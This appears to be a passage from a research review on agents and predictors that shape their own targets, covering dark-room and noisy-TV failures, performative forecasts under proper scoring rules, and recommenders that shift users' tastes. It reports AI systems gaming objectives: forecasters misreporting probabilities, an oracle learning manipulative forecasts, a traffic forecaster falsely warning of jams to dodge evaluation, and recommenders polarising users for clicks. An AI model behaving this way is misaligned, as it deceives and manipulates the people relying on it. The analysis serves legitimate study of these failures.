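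These details from the paper's appendix affect how to read the main result. SMiRL learned its skills in Tetris and Doom after people had removed the easiest ways to avoid surprise. In the cliff and pedestal tasks, the humanoid still learned to avoid falls when episodes had a fixed length, so those results don't depend on an early reset. An unstable environment pushes an agent towards useful skills when keeping order is easier than escaping the disorder, so designers who want those skills have to check what escapes exist.

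### Dark rooms in a maze

*Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues, 2021) shows more clearly what happens when an agent can escape surprise, using a maze built for the purpose. Some rooms were empty and others had lights that changed colour at random. The agent could see only a five-by-five window of squares. The SMiRL agent, which was rewarded for low surprise, stayed in the empty rooms or turned to face a wall.

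The paper also gives a formal definition of a dark room. The agent is in some true state s, such as a position in the maze, and receives an observation that the environment draws at random from a distribution p(O|s). The entropy of that distribution is the state's emission entropy, which measures how much the view varies while the agent's true situation stays the same. A state s is a dark room if

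H(p(O|S = s)) = min over all states s′ of H(p(O|S = s′))

A dark room is any state with the lowest emission entropy in its environment, even if that entropy is high, so every environment with finitely many states has at least one. If no two states can produce the same observation, the total entropy of the agent's observations is the average emission entropy plus the entropy of the states it visits. An agent that stays in one dark room minimizes the first term and reduces the second to zero.

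Fickinger and colleagues tried to get useful behaviour by making two policies take turns controlling the same body. The Control policy receives SMiRL's reward, applied to observations. The Explore policy receives the negative of the reward Control collects on its next turn, so it is rewarded for leaving Control where surprise is hard to reduce. They prove that this leads to thorough exploration if Control can always reach a dark room within its turn, because Control can then cancel any noise and Explore can gain only by varying where Control ends up.

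In the maze, this agent visited every room during training. Control first learned to go to a dark room, Explore learned to return to the flashing lights, and Control then learned to lock the door to make it harder for Explore to leave. The agent also earned the highest game score in three of four Atari games. SMiRL did best in the fourth, Freeway, where avoiding surprise largely means avoiding cars, but it tended to hide from enemies in the other games. The method works by countering Control's preference for dark rooms with an equally strong incentive to leave them. The Control policy on its own would still lock itself in.

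### Static on a television

Rewarding an agent for high prediction error seems to solve the problem of dark rooms, since nothing there would earn a reward. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of artificial curiosity, built agents on this principle in 1990, hoping that a large error would mark something the agent could learn.

A curious agent that maximises prediction error will end up in front of whatever is most random, and the standard example is a television showing static. Learning can remove the part of the loss that comes from divergence between the agent's predictions and the true probabilities, but not the part that comes from entropy, the randomness of the thing being predicted. The reward from exploring a maze therefore shrinks as the agent learns the layout, while the reward from watching a fair coin stays the same on every flip.

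Burda and colleagues tested this in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) by putting a television in a simulated maze and giving the agent a remote control that changed the channel. Agents rewarded for prediction error then took far longer to learn to reach the goal.

RND works a little differently, but it failed in the same way in the maze of Fickinger and colleagues. It rewards an agent for errors in predicting the output of a fixed, randomly built neural network that receives the agent's current view. The same view always gives the same output, so in principle the agent can learn to predict it. But random lights keep producing views that are new to the agent, so the error stays high. The RND agent explored fewer rooms than the two-policy agent, and it didn't learn to flip a switch that would have stopped the moving objects.

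An agent rewarded for high-entropy observations can strongly favour noise. Fickinger and colleagues show that an agent that maximises the entropy of its observations, and can divide its time freely between states, should spend time in each state i in proportion to e^hᵢ, where hᵢ is the entropy of the observations that state produces. Suppose three rooms each show one fixed picture and a fourth shows any of 1,000 pictures with equal probability. The first three rooms each have a weight of 1 and the fourth has a weight of 1,000, so the agent should spend 99.7 per cent of its time in the fourth.

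### Rewarding progress instead of error

Schmidhuber's response was to reward an agent only while its predictions are improving. *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) describes both permanent darkness and white noise as boring, because an agent in the dark can already predict everything and one in front of white noise will never predict any better.

He states this in terms of compression, which is closely related to prediction, because a program that predicts data well can store it in fewer bits by giving short codes to likely events. The agent keeps its entire history h of observations and actions, and a compressor that keeps trying to shorten it. If C(p, h) is the number of bits that compressor p needs to store h, the reward is

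r = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h)

or the number of bits saved by the latest improvement. A physicist who discovers the law of gravity gets a large reward, because one short formula replaces long records of falling apples and much else. After that, falling apples earn nothing.

The formula must compare the old and new compressors on the same history. If it compared the old compressor's error on old data with the new compressor's error on new data, it would reward an agent for moving from a room full of static to a dark one. Using the same data for both solves the difficulty with the loaded coin, because switching to an easier target doesn't count as progress.

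### The encryption objection

At the Singularity Summit in 2009, Schmidhuber proposed compression progress as a goal for artificial intelligence and suggested that it would lead a machine to do science and make art. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, said from the audience that the machine could earn far more reward by building a device that encrypts a regular stream of ones and zeros with a secret key, shows the machine the result, and then shows it the key.

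Suppose the device encrypts a million ones with a 256-bit key. Without the key, the output looks like a million random bits, and the compressor has to store them all. When the key appears, the compressor can replace them with a decryption program, the key, and the instruction "a million ones". If the decryption program takes 10,000 bits, the agent saves about 990,000 bits. The device then picks a new key and starts again. The compressor already has the program, so it saves almost the whole million bits in the next round.

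No agent can save more bits than it has received, and this device lets the agent come very close to that limit in every round. Science brings much less reward, because real observations contain noise that no theory removes, good theories take a long time to find, and each one is rewarded only once. The compressor can't learn to predict the keys, because each new key is as hard to guess as the last. Schmidhuber's agent loses interest in data that will apparently stay incompressible, but this agent stays interested because it has learned that the key always comes.

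The trick depends on the compressor having limited computing power. With unlimited power, it could try all 2²⁵⁶ keys, find the million encrypted 1s immediately, and make no compression progress when the device revealed the key. But Schmidhuber's theory is explicitly about observers with limited power, and he notes that the digits of π look random to a simple statistical learner although a short program generates them. Any easily generated data that looks random, followed by its explanation, would work as well as encryption.

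This thought experiment is about which behaviour scores best, so it doesn't show that a trained agent would find that behaviour. Schmidhuber also allows for combining curiosity with an external reward, which could make the device less attractive, and he sets aside the possibility that curiosity is harmful. But the thought experiment seems right as a criticism of making compression progress a machine's only goal. The agent fills its surroundings with puzzles whose answers are worthless, whereas a surprise minimiser would simplify its surroundings. An agent that is better at building can make more of these puzzles.

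Looks's short conference paper *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (2010) raises two caveats. The first, which Looks credits to Rayhawk, is that some things that count as interesting under Schmidhuber's definition do not interest people. The encryption device is a good example, and the word "pseudorandomness" in the title suggests that Looks had something similar in mind. The second starts from the fact that people discount future rewards hyperbolically, meaning that they value an immediate reward disproportionately and may later regret the choice. Looks argues that they therefore also like rewards in a form that keeps them from being satisfied too soon, and that this preference often outweighs any taste for compression progress.

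Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, revise the theory but don't answer either caveat or cite Looks. An agent can measure compression progress only after it has learned, but it has to choose what to work on beforehand, so they ask whether past progress predicts future progress. Under two standard assumptions about which data are likely, they prove that the chance of a further breakthrough falls exponentially with the extra complexity or computing effort since the last one. They found a similar pattern when they ran every program up to a certain length in three simple computing systems, with more than two billion programs in the largest case.

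On the first caveat they come close to agreeing with Looks. They write that humans and machines may make learning progress from different things, and give this as a reason not to rely on human judgements of what is interesting. The encryption device fits their definition fairly well. They call a new object interesting in context when it makes the agent's existing records easier to compress, and a key does that to a store of encrypted data. An agent that followed their advice to favour whatever produced progress most recently would, if anything, return to the device after every round. They don't discuss hyperbolic discounting.

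### When a model computes its own target

A prediction target can also become constant inside the model while nothing outside the model changes. This happens in self-supervised learning, where a model learns from unlabelled data by predicting one part of the data from another. If the model predicts the pixels of a hidden part of a picture, the data fix the target. Many image and video systems instead predict a code, a list of numbers that an encoder calculates from the hidden part. The code can leave out details that aren't worth predicting, such as the exact position of every leaf.

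Let x and y be two views of the same scene, f the encoder and g the predictor. The loss is the average over the data of

L = ‖g(f(x)) − f(y)‖²

The encoder appears on both sides, so training can reduce the loss by changing the target. If f gives the same code c for every picture and g(c) = c, the loss is zero but the code contains no information, a failure called representation collapse. The loss also falls if the codes only shrink toward a single value. If the encoder divides all its codes by ten and the predictor adjusts, the loss falls by a factor of 100, although the model predicts no better.

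Contrastive methods, such as SimCLR (2020), prevent this by training the model to pick out the matching view from several candidates. If all codes are identical, the model can do no better than chance, and with N candidates its log loss is ln N, so a constant code is no longer a good solution. VICReg (2021) instead adds a penalty when any number in the code varies too little from picture to picture, and a second penalty when different numbers carry the same information.

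In DeepMind's BYOL (2020), an encoder that gives every input the same code would still have zero loss, but the method makes training unlikely to produce one. A second encoder, whose weights are a slow-moving average of the first one's, calculates the target, and the training step treats that target as fixed. In practice, training usually produces a more useful encoder.

In 2025, large systems such as Meta's video model V-JEPA 2 and its image model DINOv3 still relied on a slowly updated second encoder. That November, Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun published LeJEPA, which does not use one. LeJEPA penalises the encoder when the distribution of its codes across many pictures departs from a Gaussian with equal spread in every direction, so an encoder that gives every picture the same code receives a large penalty. LeWorldModel (2026) used the same penalty in a small model that learns from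 raw pixels to predict the effects of actions.

The image version of SMiRL also measures surprise in a learned code. It trains the encoder to reconstruct each image, which would be impossible if every image had the same code.

Representation collapse simplifies the model's internal code but leaves the world unchanged. The photographs stay as varied as before, because an encoder that only processes stored pictures cannot change what they show. This makes the failure easy to detect, since an engineer can feed the encoder a few hundred different pictures and check whether the codes differ.

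## Forecasts that change their own outcomes

A public forecast can change what it predicts, even if the forecaster does nothing except publish it. If a newspaper reports that a bank is likely to fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure. Researchers now call such forecasts performative. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the study of them back to the economist Oskar Morgenstern. In 1928 he concluded that economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone, because any forecast with enough authority would alter the economy it described.

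Let p be the probability that a forecaster announces and f(p) the probability of the event once people have reacted to the announcement. A forecast is a fixed point if f(p) = p, which means that it is accurate even after its own effect is counted. In the 1950s Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered Morgenstern by showing that a fixed point exists whenever f is continuous. The proof can be seen on a square graph with the forecast along the bottom and the resulting probability up the side, both running from 0 to 1. A continuous f is an unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge, so it must touch the diagonal, where the two probabilities are equal. If f jumps, the line can skip over the diagonal, and then no forecast is accurate.

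There can also be several fixed points, and the mathematics of the 1950s gives no reason to expect a forecaster to choose a good one, or any of them.

### A bank run

Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate this with a newspaper whose AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the chance of a run becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

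The bracketed terms show that forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent are fixed points, meaning that each leads to a chance of a run equal to the forecast. A forecast of 30 per cent calms people slightly and leads to a 24.6 per cent chance of a run, while a forecast of 75 per cent alarms them and leads to a 77.2 per cent chance.

Suppose the newspaper rewards its system with the quadratic score, which is one minus twice the Brier loss, so higher is better. The expected score for announcing p is 1 − 2p² − 2f(p)(1 − 2p). Putting their function into this formula gives the following figures.

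| Announced chance of a run | Resulting chance of a run | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.838 |
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.844 |
| 10% (fixed point) | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% (fixed point) | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% (fixed point) | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

The performative optimum is the forecast with the best expected score once its effect on the outcome is counted. In this case, it is the forecast that a run is certain, which is false because the bank would still have about a 5 per cent chance of avoiding one. Among the honest forecasts, 10 and 90 per cent have the same expected score, so a system limited to honest forecasts would have no reason to prefer 10 per cent, which would probably save the bank.

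The Brier loss is the sum of the variance of the outcome and a term for the forecaster's error. A forecast of 90 per cent gives a variance of 0.090 and an error term of zero. A forecast of 100 per cent lowers the variance to 0.051 and raises the error term only to 0.003. The system therefore has a lower loss with the 100 per cent forecast, which is slightly less accurate but makes the bank's outcome much more predictable.

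The log score penalises false certainty without limit, so it rules out announcing a 100 per cent chance of a run on the bank. But the best report under that rule is still about 97 per cent, which makes the actual chance of a run about 94 per cent.

### Why honesty stops paying

A proper scoring rule guarantees that honest forecasts score best in expectation when the probability of the event doesn't depend on the forecast. If the forecast influences the event, each possible forecast comes with a different probability, and the guarantee no longer applies.

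When a system slightly exaggerates an accurate forecast, the penalty for inaccuracy under the Brier loss grows with the square of the exaggeration, so it is tiny at first. The gain from a more predictable outcome grows in direct proportion to the exaggeration. Some exaggeration therefore improves the score, unless the outcome doesn't respond to the forecast at all or the event is exactly as likely as not. In the second case, a small push in either direction gains almost nothing.

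A straight-line response makes the trade-off easy to calculate. Let h be the fixed point and a the number of percentage points by which the outcome moves for each point the forecast moves:

f(p) = h + a(p − h)

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, studied this response for positive a, along with a possible penalty for forecasters whom an audit catches misreporting. Without the penalty, and with a below one half, the report with the lowest expected Brier loss is

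p = h + a(2h − 1)/(2 − 4a)

or the nearest possible probability if this falls outside the range from 0 to 1. For an event whose only accurate forecast is 70 per cent, the results are:

| Response to each point of forecast (a) | Best report | Resulting chance | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% | 0.210 |
| 0.25 | 80% | 72.5% | 0.205 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 85% | 0.150 |

With a response of a quarter of a point, the system misstates the chance by 7.5 points to gain only 0.005 in score. That error harms anyone who wanted to know the chance, but the score doesn't measure the harm. Once the response reaches half a point, the system scores best by claiming certainty.

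### How dishonest the best report can be

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every strictly proper scoring rule can reward an inaccurate forecast over an accurate one. For any such rule, and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a world in which that probability is the only fixed point, yet another report scores better. They start with a world where the event's probability always matches the forecast. In that world, some other forecast always scores higher than the chosen one. They then weaken the forecast's influence very slightly, so that only the chosen forecast remains exactly accurate. The higher-scoring forecast is now a little inaccurate, but its score has barely changed, so it still beats the chosen one.

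To test whether this case was unusual, they considered smooth response functions drawn at random from a broad class. With probability one, no forecast strictly between the extremes was both accurate and optimal. Such a forecast can be both only if the incentive to make the outcome more predictable is exactly zero at a fixed point.

They also bound the damage. Let L be the largest number of points by which the outcome can move per point of forecast. For two outcomes and the quadratic score, the best report p satisfies

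|p − f(p)| ≤ L × |p − ½|

In the table above, the system that reports 80 per cent is wrong by 7.5 points, exactly 0.25 × 30, so the bound can't be improved there. The error cannot exceed half of L, or 12.5 points when L is 0.25. Under the log score, the corresponding limit is about 5.6 points because that rule penalises overconfidence more heavily.

When there are only two outcomes, a designer who knows L can make the error as small as desired by choosing a scoring rule whose penalty for misreporting rises exponentially with the probability. At every point, the penalty then outweighs the gain from influencing the outcome. However, such a rule penalizes errors heavily at some probabilities and hardly at all at others. If L is 0.5 and the permitted error is about 0.7 of a percentage point, a small mistake near two thirds is penalized about 360 times as heavily as the same mistake near one half.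 A system trained on such a score might never learn to forecast well near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule that achieves this accuracy has the same defect.

Even a forecaster that is almost perfectly honest is not neutral, because the rule still favours the highest or lowest fixed point when there are several. In the bank example, it would favour the 90 per cent forecast if the designer labelled "run" as the first outcome, and the 10 per cent forecast if the designer swapped the labels. A designer could choose the labels to protect the bank, but would first have to know which outcome was good.

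With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. When there are two outcomes, a forecaster can misreport a probability only by raising or lowering it, and the designer can penalise both heavily. With three, the possible forecasts form a triangle, crossed by contour lines along which honest forecasts earn the same score. In the proof, the forecaster loses little score by moving its forecast along one of these lines, and the true probabilities respond by shifting towards higher scores. The unavoidable error shrinks only in proportion to the forecaster's influence, L. The proof guarantees an error of only about 1.3 per cent of L when L is small, so it rules out perfection without showing that large errors are inevitable.

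Simulations suggest that the errors are often larger than that minimum. Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random linear worlds with five outcomes and found the best report under the quadratic score in 948 of them; the other runs took too long. The distance between the report and the true probabilities had a mean of 0.100 and a median of 0.076. Overstating one outcome's probability by 7 percentage points and understating another's by 7 gives a distance of about 0.1. The abstract describes errors above 5 to 10 per cent as common. The figures depend on how the worlds were drawn, and worlds that respond randomly to the report probably give the forecaster much more influence than most real forecasters have. The errors also tended to be larger when the fixed point was further from equal probabilities for all five outcomes, as one would expect if the forecaster was exaggerating existing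 differences in probability.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proves more broadly that ordinary scoring rules fail when there is no limit on how sharply people may react to a forecast, even if the forecaster states separately what would happen under each possible reaction. The two-outcome result is consistent with this because it assumes a known limit on the reaction and accepts a small error. The limit is therefore essential, but someone who asks an oracle for advice will rarely know it.

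### Stable models and optimal models

Machine learning researchers make the same distinction under other names. Deploying a model may change the data it is later used on. For example, a lender's risk estimates can affect the interest rates that borrowers pay, and so how many default. A model is performatively stable if it does at least as well as any other model on the data that its own deployment produces. The performative optimum is the model with the lowest loss when each model is judged on the data that its own deployment would produce. For probability forecasts scored by a strictly proper rule, a stable forecast is the same as a fixed point.

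Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, give an example that fits in two lines. A model publishes one number, θ, as its estimate of a quantity. The quantity always averages μ, but its standard deviation is εθ, so a higher estimate makes it more erratic. The expected loss, using half the squared error, is

½(μ − θ)² + ½ε²θ²

The only stable estimate is the true average, θ = μ, but the loss is lowest at θ = μ/(1 + ε²). If μ is 10 and ε is 0.5, an estimate of 10 leaves a standard deviation of 5 and a loss of 12.5. An estimate of 8 is wrong by 2 on average, but it reduces the standard deviation to 4 and the loss to 10. A statistician would see from the resulting data that 8 was too low, but correcting it to 10 would raise the loss.

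In another of their examples, outcomes follow an exponential distribution whose mean and standard deviation both equal the model's prediction. Every model is therefore stable, because its prediction always matches the average outcome. Predicting zero is optimal, because every outcome is then zero and there is no error. If the outcomes were incomes or harvests, the best-scoring model would reduce them all to zero.

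An accurate forecaster can even have the worst score available. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, considers an event whose probability is one percentage point above the forecast when the forecast is 50 per cent or less, and one point below it otherwise. No single forecast is exactly right, but a forecaster who picks at random between 50 per cent and slightly above it is right on average, and passes any reasonable statistical test of accuracy to within any chosen margin. Its squared error is about 0.25, the highest possible in this example. Forecasting 0 or 100 per cent reduces the error to 0.01.

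Perdomo reaches the opposite conclusion to Oesterheld and colleagues. He regards the accurate forecaster as a poor one, because it explains none of the variation in outcomes, and argues that a good predictor should steer them. His motivating cases are predictions of illness and poverty, which people make to prevent both. But in his example, forecasts of 0 and 100 per cent earn the same score. If the event is heart disease, the squared error is as low when almost everyone falls ill as when almost nobody does. People may want a prediction to steer outcomes, but they need an objective other than accuracy to choose the direction.

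Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call fitting a model to today's data "learning" and shifting the data to suit the model "steering". Steering is harder to get right. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that anyone can check whether a model is stable by collecting data after its release and looking for a better fit. Checking whether it is optimal requires knowing what data every other model would have produced. Under suitable conditions, repeated retraining on fresh data leads to a stable model rather than an optimal one. To reach the optimum, a system needs a way to learn or work out the effects of forecasts that nobody has made yet.

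### How bad a self-confirming forecast can be

Building a predictor that reports only fixed points may not be enough. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argues that such self-confirming forecasts can be arbitrarily bad even though they are accurate.

He imagines a donor who has written a charity a cheque for £1,000,000 but is willing to give as much as £2,000,000. Before handing it over, the donor asks the charity to predict the gift, then gives £1 less than the prediction. The only accurate prediction is zero, and the charity gets nothing. If the donor instead gives £1 more than the prediction, up to the maximum, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000. The size of the original cheque makes no difference in either case. A £1 adjustment by the donor is enough to move the accurate prediction to one end of the range, however wide the range is.

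The example depends on the donor following the prediction almost pound for pound. Suppose the donor moves only part of the way from the original cheque towards the prediction, then subtracts £1. If the donor moves halfway, the self-confirming gift is £2 below the original cheque. At 99 per cent of the way it is £100 below, and it reaches zero only at 99.9999 per cent. So if a prediction has only weak influence, self-confirming forecasts stay close to what would have happened anyway, at least when the response is smooth. Armstrong doubts that real donors behave like this one, and thinks the clearest real cases, such as close elections, tend to be situations that could easily have gone either way.

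Armstrong is more worried about forecasts that give people new ideas. Suppose the owner of a company that earns $100,000 a year asks an AI system to forecast next year's profit. If the answer is zero, the owner may assume that the system has predicted a disaster and close the company, which makes the forecast come true. If the answer is $10 million, the owner may search for the only project that could earn that much and risk everything on it. Armstrong even suggests that a forecast's digits, read as letters, could spell the beginning of "superintelligence" and so show the owner what to build. In each case the forecast changes behaviour so much that the outcome can't be inferred from what would have happened without it.

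Armstrong argues that a predictor could gradually learn to make forecasts that bring about their own success. Ordinary forecasts already change behaviour a little, so a system that learns from results would come to favour the ones that people tend to fulfil, such as a forecast of zero profit, and would get better at influencing its readers. He was replying to a reader who objected that a simple system trained to continue past sequences could not find such forecasts, because those sequences contain no examples of them. Armstrong accepts that a system without a good model of the world, which had only ever made routine stock market forecasts, would be unlikely to hit suddenly on a highly manipulative one.

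The reply seems right for a system that keeps learning from the results of its own published forecasts, and much weaker for one that doesn't. The coded message is also much harder to produce than the forecast of zero profit, because the system must predict how a particular reader would react to a number that nobody has ever announced, and must find that number among billions of others. A predictor that looks for any fixed point has no special reason to choose an extreme one, whereas a predictor that maximises its score does. The score-maximising predictor also doesn't need a fixed point to be a concern. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* treats attempts to influence events as a concern even when they don't end in a forecast that comes true.

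### Forecasts that defeat themselves

Many forecasts make the outcome they predict less likely. When polls make a candidate look certain to win, some of that candidate's supporters may stay at home.

Boeken and colleagues give an extreme version based on Covid-19. If the forecast chance of many infections is above 50 per cent, the government orders social distancing and infections stay low. If it is 50 per cent or below, the government does nothing and infections soar. Every possible forecast is therefore wrong, a difficulty sometimes called the prophet's dilemma. More confident forecasts score worse. A forecast of 90 per cent has a Brier loss of 0.81 because infections stay low, and a forecast of 10 per cent has the same loss because infections soar. The best forecast is 50 per cent, which has a loss of 0.25, the same as for a fair coin, even though the outcome is completely determined once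 the forecast is out.

Milder resistance also weakens the incentive to misreport. Suppose the only accurate forecast for the earlier event is still 70 per cent, but the true chance now moves a quarter of a point in the opposite direction for each point the forecast changes. The best report is then 66.7 per cent, which raises the true chance to 70.8 per cent. The forecaster still benefits from a more predictable outcome, but it has to understate the chance to get one. Each point of misreporting opens a gap of 1.25 points between the forecast and the true chance, compared with 0.75 when the outcome follows the forecast. The best report is therefore only about 3 points from the accurate forecast, instead of 10, and it reduces the Brier loss only from 0.210 to 0.208.

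Chan models a response in which extreme forecasts pull the probability back towards 50 per cent, as with the complacent voters. Suppose a candidate would have an 80 per cent chance of winning without a published forecast. Publishing one makes some supporters complacent, so the accurate public forecast is 73 per cent. The forecast with the best Brier score is 68 per cent, which leaves the candidate with a 76 per cent chance. The forecaster makes the result more certain by understating the favourite's lead, but it is still less certain than it would have been with no forecast.

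Self-defeating reactions therefore limit how far a forecaster can push an event towards certainty. They give less protection when the forecaster can choose which event it will be tested on. Boeken and colleagues describe a forecaster who covers two roads, one of them prone to unpredictable jams. The forecaster falsely announces a severe jam on that road, which sends every driver to the other one, where traffic is easy to predict. Its forecast for the second road scores well because it is accurate. Its forecast for the first can't be checked because the warning kept all the drivers away.

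## Making people and markets easier to predict

A traffic forecaster that sends every driver to the more predictable road changes what people do, but not what they want. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that social media algorithms change what people want as well. These algorithms, called recommender systems, choose which posts or videos each user sees, usually to get clicks. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell wrote that such a system can get more clicks by changing users' preferences until their behaviour becomes easier to predict. He added that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so making users' views more extreme can increase clicks. He repeated the argument in the BBC's Reith Lectures in 2021, where, according to Computing's *Social media*, he also claimed that these algorithms already control what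 people take in more successfully than any dictator in history.

Russell's argument depends on three claims: that changing users would bring in more clicks, that an algorithm can learn to change them, and that the algorithms companies now run do so. Simulations can test the second claim, but only evidence from real platforms can establish the third.

### Why changing users could pay

Suppose a recommender serves someone who clicks on half of all political posts and half of all sports posts. Ten posts of either kind bring five clicks on average. If a few weeks of angry political posts raise the click rate on politics to 80 per cent, ten political posts will then bring eight clicks on average. The recommender gains from changing a person's tastes if its choices can change them, if some tastes bring more clicks than others, and if its score includes later clicks.

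Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, suggest that some tastes might bring more clicks because a platform has more content for them, or because strong tastes produce more engagement than mild ones. They also point out that the usual measures of engagement don't account for changes in preferences, so a system that completely overwrote someone's preferences would score well as long as the person stayed engaged.

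The incentive is therefore probably common, but it may be weak, because changing someone's tastes is slow and uncertain, while showing people what they already like gets clicks immediately.

### A recommender that polarised simulated users

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) tested whether a standard algorithm would learn to change its users. They call user tampering "learnable" when a recommender could raise its expected reward by changing users' opinions. A recommender "exploits" user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect opinions.

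In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the recommender showed one user 30 posts in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and received a point for each click. It had a record of the posts shown and the user's clicks, but no direct information about the user's opinions. Of the five kinds of user, the "strong left" user initially clicked on 40 per cent of left-wing posts and 10 per cent of the others, while the centrist clicked on 40 per cent of centrist posts and 20 per cent of the others. Each time left-wing or right-wing users saw a post from the opposite side, they became more likely, on average, to click on posts from their own side. Click rates could not rise above 75 per cent.

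The recommender used Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error how much reward each action will eventually bring in each situation. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a simple version because it provably converges on the best policy, and ran the trained recommender 10,000 times with each user. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed left-wing users left-wing and centrist posts, and their clicks revealed their leaning. In the second quarter, it showed them mostly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked. It then switched to left-wing posts, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It mostly showed centrists what they already liked, since it could not change their tastes. The same pattern appeared with four kinds of user not included in the training.

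The polarising policy can increase total clicks. If each opposing post raised the strong left user's click rate on left-wing posts by a tenth, seven of them would take it from 40 per cent to the cap. Those seven posts would bring 0.7 clicks and the remaining 23, all left-wing, would bring about 17, compared with 12 clicks from showing left-wing posts throughout. In the actual simulation, however, a much cruder rule did about as well. It recommended posts at random for the first third of the session and then used only the source with the best click rate. Training still converged on the polarising policy each time Kasirzadeh and Evans repeated it.

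The strong left user also illustrates the difference between maximising clicks and maximising predictability. The best forecast of whether this user will click on a left-wing post has an expected log loss of 0.67 when the click rate is 40 per cent and 0.56 when it is 75 per cent, so polarisation makes the user somewhat more predictable. But the user ignores nine right-wing posts in ten, and the best forecast of those clicks has an expected loss of only 0.33. A system scored only on predicting clicks would therefore score better by continuing to show this user right-wing posts, whereas Russell's recommender benefits from predictability only when it comes with more clicks.

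Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into their simulation. They based it partly on a 2018 experiment by Bail and colleagues, who paid Republican and Democratic Twitter users to spend a month following an account that shared messages from the other side. Republicans became more conservative, but the leftward shift among Democrats was not statistically significant. The simulation applied the effect to both sides and made it permanent. It shows that an ordinary algorithm can learn to use such an effect without any built-in knowledge of it, but it doesn't measure how strong the effect is in real people.

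### Measuring and penalising changes in taste

Carroll and colleagues built Russell's incentive into their simulation more directly. They represented each user's tastes as a direction on a circle. A post was worth more to a user the closer it lay to that direction, and posts pointing the opposite way had negative value. Users chose posts partly at random, but those whose tastes lay near certain directions chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. Over time, users drifted towards tastes that they expected the recommendations to satisfy.

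One recommender was myopic, maximising only immediate engagement. Another used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over the whole session and drove users with similar starting tastes into one small region of the circle. The myopic recommender did the same to a lesser degree, so a system can change its users without planning ahead.

To measure the change, Carroll and colleagues estimated how much users would have valued the posts they chose if their tastes had stayed the same, or had developed under random recommendations. They then trained two more recommenders whose reward included these two values as well as engagement. The table gives averages over 1,000 simulated runs.

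| Tastes used to value the chosen posts | Myopic | Long-term | Myopic with penalty | Long-term with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes the user actually developed | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Tastes after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

The unpenalised long-term recommender got the most engagement, but its users ended up with posts that had slightly negative value by their original standards. The penalty fixed this but reduced engagement by about 30 per cent, which a company might not accept.

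These figures depend on the designer knowing how users' tastes change. Carroll and colleagues therefore also trained a model to infer this from 7,500 recorded histories of ten choices each, and trained recommenders on the model instead of the simulated users. The penalty still worked, as the three values in the table added up to 15.52 with it and 3.36 without it. The model ranked the recommenders correctly but badly underestimated the harm, estimating the total without the penalty at 7.17, more than twice the true figure.

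The penalty also applies to every unfamiliar change, including changes that people would welcome, such as a new interest in classical music. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a long-term recommender would act on its incentive to change users, and they note that not every real setting will be like that.

### Evidence from real platforms

To confirm Russell's claim about existing systems, researchers would have to show that a recommender changed its users, that the change made their clicks more predictable, and that the system learned to cause the change because it led to later clicks. The last step is especially hard to show because extreme posts may get clicks immediately, so a recommender that didn't account for its effect on tastes might show the same posts. Some companies train systems for long-term engagement, and Facebook has used reinforcement learning to decide which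 notifications to send. But in 2022 Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had measured how much recommenders manipulate preferences in practice, and the main experiments since then have measured political attitudes rather than predictability.

Several experiments found that changing people's social media feeds had little or no effect on polarisation. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave more than 20,000 users on each of Facebook and Instagram either the normal feed or one that showed the newest posts first, for three months around the 2020 US election. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms, but their political polarisation did not change significantly. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues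 cut the share of posts from like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on hostility to the other party or on ideological extremity.

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which nearly 9,000 people used a site that resembled YouTube, with recommendations that were either politically balanced or slanted. Even heavily slanted recommendations had little effect on participants' policy views.

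These null results are evidence against large, fast effects, but they don't rule out slow ones. The Facebook and Instagram users had seen ranked feeds for years before the experiment, and most of the people around them kept seeing ranked feeds during it.

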